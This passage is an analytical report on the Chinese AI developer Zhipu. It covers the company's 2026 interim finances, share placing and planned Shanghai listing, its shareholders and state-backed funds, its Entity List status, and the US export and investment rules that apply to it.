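The net loss fell by RMB285.9 million year on year in the first half of 2026 only because the redemption charge shrank by RMB407.2 million after the redemption rights ended in January. The operating loss grew by 13%. The adjusted loss rose by 12.1%, but this figure includes investment gains and associates' profits, which increased from RMB23.9 million to RMB194.5 million. Without those items, it would have risen by about 22%.

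Zhipu's results are good evidence of operating leverage outside research. Selling and administration cost 29% less than a year earlier, even though revenue grew. Before research spending, Zhipu's operating loss shrank from RMB304.6 million to RMB15.4 million, so the rest of the business nearly broke even. Research spending grew by 33.6%, much more slowly than sales. MiniMax did worse on this measure, with an adjusted loss that more than doubled in the same half-year, according to Mo and Baptista.

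Zhipu's direct costs grew more than sevenfold, faster than revenue, as it moved from on-premise projects to lower-margin cloud services. This growth weakens the company's argument. Gross profit rose by RMB156.2 million while research spending rose by RMB536.5 million, so the increase in gross profit covered less than a third of the increase in research spending.

At the gross margin of early 2026, Zhipu would need about RMB9.1 billion in revenue every six months to cover its research, selling and administrative costs, nearly ten times its actual revenue. At the 50% margin of a year earlier, it would need RMB4.8 billion. Both figures apply only if those costs stay fixed, which is unlikely. GLM-5.3 kept the size and design of GLM-5.2 and improved on it with a month of further training, but Zhipu is also training a larger model from scratch.

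Zhipu uses its own measure, the "compute multiplier", which is platform revenue per yuan spent on computing, both for training and for serving customers. It reports that this rose about 14-fold in a year. Since platform revenue rose 28-fold, computing spending must have roughly doubled. If computing services were 70% of research spending in early 2025, computing spending a year later was somewhat above RMB2 billion. That was still more than twice the company's revenue, and each yuan spent on computing brought in less than 40 fen.

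The objection was therefore right about the cost of serving customers but too pessimistic about the other costs. To become profitable, Zhipu now mainly needs a higher cloud margin and needs research spending to grow by less than gross profit in absolute terms, which it has yet to achieve.

### The share price and new money

Zhipu's share price rose sharply after its IPO despite the company's losses. The shares, sold at HK$116.20 in January, reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). They closed at HK$2,094 the day after GLM-5.2 was released in June, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). By 22 June the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026).

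A high share price lets a company raise money while giving up less of its ownership. In July Zhipu sold 19,780,000 shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each in a placing (a private sale arranged by a bank). *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) suggests that the market welcomed the news. The placing raised HK$31.37 billion after costs, more than six times the net proceeds of the January offer. The shares sold made up 4.2% of the enlarged company, compared with 9.65% in January.

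The new money, about RMB27.2 billion, would last Zhipu more than three years at its early 2026 spending rate. It also greatly reduced the company's dependence on bank loans, which had grown from RMB137.2 million at the end of 2024 to RMB2,224.8 million in June 2026.

The timing of the placing was fortunate for Zhipu. According to Google's market data, the shares peaked at HK$2,980 but traded between HK$603 and HK$660 on a trading day after the August results. Buyers in the placing had by then lost about 60%, although the shares still traded at more than five times the January IPO price. The fall did not reduce Zhipu's cash, but at that price the company would have to issue about two and a half times as many shares to raise the same sum.

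Zhipu also plans to sell shares in Shanghai. On 1 June it announced that it hoped to raise RMB15 billion there: RMB12 billion for general-purpose models, RMB2 billion for its cloud platform and RMB1 billion for working capital. Caijing reported that on 17 June Zhipu's compulsory preparation for the listing reached the acceptance stage, in which the regulator checks the work of the bank, now Guotai Haitong Securities. On 18 June the Shanghai exchange clarified its rules for promising AI companies that do not yet have substantial revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*).

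After acceptance, Zhipu must apply to the exchange and then register the sale with the national regulator. It reported neither step in its interim results of 31 August. The delay matters less than it would have before July, because the placing raised nearly twice what Zhipu wants to raise in Shanghai.

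## Shareholders, state funds and US restrictions

Before the Hong Kong offer, five founders, a holding partnership called Beijing Lianpai, and two partnerships that hold shares for employees, Huihui and Zhideng, together held 33.03% of Zhipu. All of them have agreed to vote together, so Hong Kong's rules treated them as a single controlling shareholder.

Liu Debing, the chairman, controlled most of the group's votes. He personally owned only 0.23% of Zhipu, but he made the decisions for all three partnerships as their general partner, so he controlled 25.2% of the company's votes. The other members of Huihui and Zhideng, about 450 staff, former staff and interns, would profit if the shares rose but had no say in how Liu voted them. Tang Jie, a co-founder, had the largest personal stake, at 6.66%. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, owned 0.10% directly and about a fifth of Huihui.

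New share sales have since diluted the group's stake to 30.2% at the listing and 29.8% after the over-allotment, just below the 30% at which Hong Kong's rules normally class a shareholder as controlling. The July placing would have reduced it to about 28.6% if the group bought no shares and Zhipu issued no others. Legend Capital, the largest outside investor, had 6.73% before the offer.

At the listing, three of the nine directors were founders and a fourth was an employee. Two others came from investors, one from Legend and one from Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. The remaining three were independent.

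### Eight rounds of investment

Zhipu and its investors signed the agreements for the eight rounds between 2021 and May 2025. The RMB8,364.2 million total includes RMB20.4 million of intellectual property, which the first investor contributed instead of cash.

| Round | Raised (RMB million) | Company's value afterwards (RMB million) | Largest investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | 20.4 | 407 | Innovation Zhiyuan |
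| A | 152.0 | 852 | Tongzhi Investments |
| B1 | 208.0 | 2,108 | Legend Capital |
| B2 | 410.1 | 3,210 | Meituan |
| B3 | 609.0 | 4,572 | Capital Today |
| B4 | 1,228.8 | 7,229 | Tencent |
| B5 | 1,358.9 | 13,359 | Ant Group |
| B6 | 4,377.0 | 24,377 | Haihe Fuxin Youda |

Each valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. These figures probably overstate the company's value, because investors' shares carried protections, such as redemption rights and priority in a liquidation, that the founders' shares lacked.

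Several of China's largest internet companies held stakes before the offer, including Meituan (4.27%), Ant (3.99%) and Tencent (1.73%). Malay Mail (2025) also names Alibaba as an investor. Alibaba is not listed under its own name among the main shareholders, but four people who have held senior posts there control Hangzhou Duoxiang Network Technology, which owned 1.68%. Qiming Venture Partners, a private venture capital firm, held 2.49%. Prosperity7, a fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, held 1.23%, for which it paid RMB213 million in 2024.

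The largest investor in each round from B1 to B5 was a private company or a privately managed fund. State funds supplied about RMB3.65 billion, or 83%, of the B6 round.

### Tracing the state money

Chinese investment funds are usually partnerships. The general partner manages the fund and votes its shares, often contributing less than 1% of the money, and limited partners supply the rest. A government can therefore control a fund's decisions, finance the fund, or do both. Local governments mostly hold their interests in these funds through agencies that supervise state-owned assets.

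The table below covers the funds whose ownership the prospectus describes. Stakes are those before the offer, and payments exclude money spent on shares bought from other investors.

| Fund | Stake | Paid to Zhipu (RMB million) | Government body | State-controlled manager | Mostly state capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | 3.90% | 950 | Wuqing District, Tianjin | No | Yes |
| Zhongguancun Science City | 2.05% | 500 | Haidian District, Beijing | Yes | Yes |
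| Zhuhai Huafa | 2.05% | 500 | Zhuhai city | Yes | Yes |
| Zhihui Linghang | 2.05% | 500 | Pudong, Shanghai | No | Yes |
| Dachen Chuanghong | 2.04% | 106 | Hunan Province | Yes | Unknown |
| Beijing AI fund | 1.98% | 400 | Beijing city | Jointly | Yes |
| Social Security Zhongguancun fund | 1.66% | 229 | National Council for Social Security Fund | No | Yes |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | 1.44% | 350 | Hangzhou city | Yes | Yes |
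| Daxing Industrial Fund | 1.23% | 300 | Daxing District, Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| High-tech Orinno | 1.23% | 300 | Chengdu High-tech Zone | Yes | Yes |
| Junlian Jinfan | 0.44% | 50 | Xiamen city | No | Yes |

Haihe Fuxin Youda, the largest, got 66.4% of its capital from two companies controlled by Wuqing District, but a private businessman, Wei Lidong, controls its manager. Zhihui Linghang also has a private manager, although Pudong's government companies provided 99.8% of its money. Legend Capital manages both the social security fund and Junlian Jinfan, so their shares also count towards Legend's 6.73%. Beijing's AI fund has two general partners, one under the city government and the other under Qiming.

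Before the offer, funds with a state-controlled manager held 12.0% of Zhipu, or 10.0% without the jointly managed AI fund. Funds with mostly state capital held 18.0%. That figure excludes Dachen Chuanghong because the prospectus does not identify its 49 limited partners. Funds that meet either definition of a state fund held a combined 20.1%, which the offer diluted to 18.4%.

These figures are probably slightly low. Zhipu generally described an investor's owners only if the investor held at least 1%, so some smaller shareholders may also have state backing. The count also excludes any shares state investors bought in the IPO.

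Together these funds paid Zhipu about RMB4.2 billion, half the money it raised before the listing, for only a fifth of the shares. Most of them invested late, when the shares were expensive.

In June 2025, OpenAI said that Zhipu had received more than US$1.4 billion in state-backed investment. This cannot all have been state money invested in Zhipu's shares. Zhipu had by then completed all eight funding rounds, which raised about US$1.2 billion from all investors, including Meituan, Tencent and Aramco's fund. The state funds in the table invested less than US$600 million. OpenAI may have included money promised but not yet paid, or support other than share purchases. But its broader point that the Chinese state was a major backer is well supported, because no private investor put in as much as Haihe Fuxin Youda.

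### What the state's stake confers

The funds belong to different levels of government and to rival cities. Zhipu says it knows of no ties among its earlier investors beyond those it disclosed. No director came from a state-controlled fund manager. Earlier investors had special rights, including rights to information and to nominate directors, but these ended with the listing, and the funds now have the same votes per share as other shareholders.

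Chinese company law lets holders of 1% of a company's shares put proposals to a shareholders' meeting and holders of 10% call one. Major changes, such as a merger or new articles of association, need two-thirds of the votes present. The state funds hold 18.4% between them, so even voting together they could block such a change only if less than about 55% of the shares were represented. The founders' group, which held 30.2% at the listing, could block one at any turnout up to about 90%.

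Local governments may have wanted business in their area more than influence over Zhipu's decisions. In October 2024 Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary with registered capital of RMB950 million, and in December Haihe Fuxin Youda, a fund financed largely by a Tianjin district, invested the same amount in Zhipu. A Beijing subsidiary founded in September 2024 has registered capital of RMB300 million, which is also the amount the Daxing fund invested in December. Chinese local governments often use such funds to attract companies, though the matching figures do not prove that these investments came with conditions. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Zhuhai, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Shanghai, and the governments of all four cities financed funds on the list.

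Shareholdings are a poor measure of the state's power over Zhipu, because Chinese regulators can restrict its products and share sales without owning any shares, and public bodies are among its customers. The state funds can also sell their shares after their lock-up ends in January 2027. Haihe Fuxin Youda's shares would be worth about HK$9.5 billion at HK$603 each, the low on a trading day after the August results. It could not sell them all in Hong Kong at once, because at the listing it converted only 30% of them into shares that can trade there.

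### The Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers now need a licence to provide them with anything covered by US export rules, and the department generally refuses such licences, according to Malay Mail.

The official reason in the Federal Register is that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, gives the same reason in its announcement, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The stated reason does not identify a product, contract or military customer, so outsiders cannot test it. Zhipu replied at the time that the decision had no factual basis. The prospectus does not settle the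 dispute, since it leaves most customers unnamed.

Investors continued to fund Zhipu after the US added it to the Entity List. In the next four months, it completed the rest of the B6 round, worth RMB2,455 million, though about three-quarters of that came from state funds. By December 2025 it had not asked the US to remove it from the list, and it planned to build up a record of compliance first.

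### Did Zhipu depend on American chips?

Zhipu states in the summary of the prospectus that it "did not rely on any EAR item" during the track record period. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules, cover US-origin goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign products if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%, and some foreign products made directly with controlled US technology. An advanced chip made in Taiwan can therefore be an EAR item.

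The longer account in the business chapter weakens the claim. Zhipu acknowledges there that it lawfully bought computing hardware containing American AI chips during the track record period, most recently in August 2023. Such hardware normally lasts several years, so Zhipu was probably still using some of it in 2024 and 2025. "Did not rely" can be true only if it means that Zhipu could have managed without this hardware.

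Zhipu stopped buying American chips in August 2023, 17 months before it was added to the Entity List and two months before the US tightened its general limits on chip sales to China. This timing supports Zhipu's view that the listing changed little in the short run. Zhipu paid its largest hardware supplier RMB191.2 million in 2024, and if its account is accurate, none of that money bought items subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

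The largest gap in the claim is rented computing. Zhipu states that it has bought no AI chips since January 2025 and has instead used Chinese cloud providers whose services fall outside the US Export Administration Regulations. Those rules govern the supply of chips, but generally not remote access to chips someone else owns. Zhipu's statement would therefore be accurate even if it trained every model on rented Nvidia chips. The prospectus gives the location and registered capital of the main computing suppliers but not the chips they use. Zhipu warned investors about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend export controls to cloud access.

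In 2025 Zhipu switched from leasing machines to using computing services. US restrictions may explain the switch, since taking delivery of a leased American server could require a licence, while sending work to a cloud provider's server would not. The reason could equally have been commercial.

Better evidence of independence from American hardware came in January 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company now also runs models on Chinese-made chips. However, running a finished model is less demanding than training one, and an image generator is weak evidence of how Zhipu trains its largest language models.

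Chinese-made chips can also fall under US rules. The US added the chip designer Sophgo to the Entity List at the same time as Zhipu, after investigators found that a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Malay Mail. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach its rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licence. Moving to Huawei chips makes Zhipu less dependent on American suppliers, but its computing may still be subject to US law.

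### The unlisted subsidiaries

Zhipu also argued that the restrictions covered only the ten named companies. It relied on Commerce Department guidance that subsidiaries and sister companies are legally distinct from a company on the list. On this reading, an unlisted subsidiary could receive American chips as long as it did not pass them to a listed company or act as a front for one.

The argument matters because the two companies that Zhipu identifies as its principal subsidiaries, founded in Tianjin and Beijing in autumn 2024, are not on the list. More than a dozen other subsidiaries are also not on it. In practice, the separation could be hard to maintain. If an unlisted subsidiary trained a model on American chips for its listed parent, the US authorities might well ask whether the parent was the real user. Zhipu's internal policy forbids unlisted subsidiaries from supplying EAR items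 to listed ones, and its lawyers judged its controls adequate if staff followed them.

The US has already removed the legal basis for this argument once. On 29 September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. Zhipu owned 70% of one subsidiary in its corporate chart and all of the others, so the rule covered them all. After a trade truce with China, the department suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, so Zhipu's argument was correct again when it published the prospectus in December.

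The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Unless the department extended it, the ownership rule has applied again since 10 November, and the unlisted subsidiaries need the same licences as their parent. That would have little immediate effect if Zhipu really buys no American chips, but it would remove the simplest lawful way to start buying them again.

### Why American investors had to wait

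The Entity List restricts supplies to the companies on it, not ownership of their shares. A separate US rule, in force since January 2025, limits American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, including AI. Based on Zhipu's activities alone, American investors would only have had to notify the US government. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule instead banned them from buying its shares before they were publicly traded.

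The US rule exempts publicly traded securities, but shares in an initial offering are not yet trading when investors buy them. Zhipu therefore had to exclude Americans, including those living abroad, from its offering at HK$116.20 a share. The exemption applied once trading began on the morning of 8 January, and an American fund could then buy the shares from other investors.

The US rule treats early investors differently from people who buy a few shares on an exchange because early investors often bring a company contacts, advice and credibility as well as money. Exchange buyers usually bring none of these, and their payment goes to the seller. The ban kept many potential US buyers out of the offer, but institutions elsewhere still ordered far more shares than were available.
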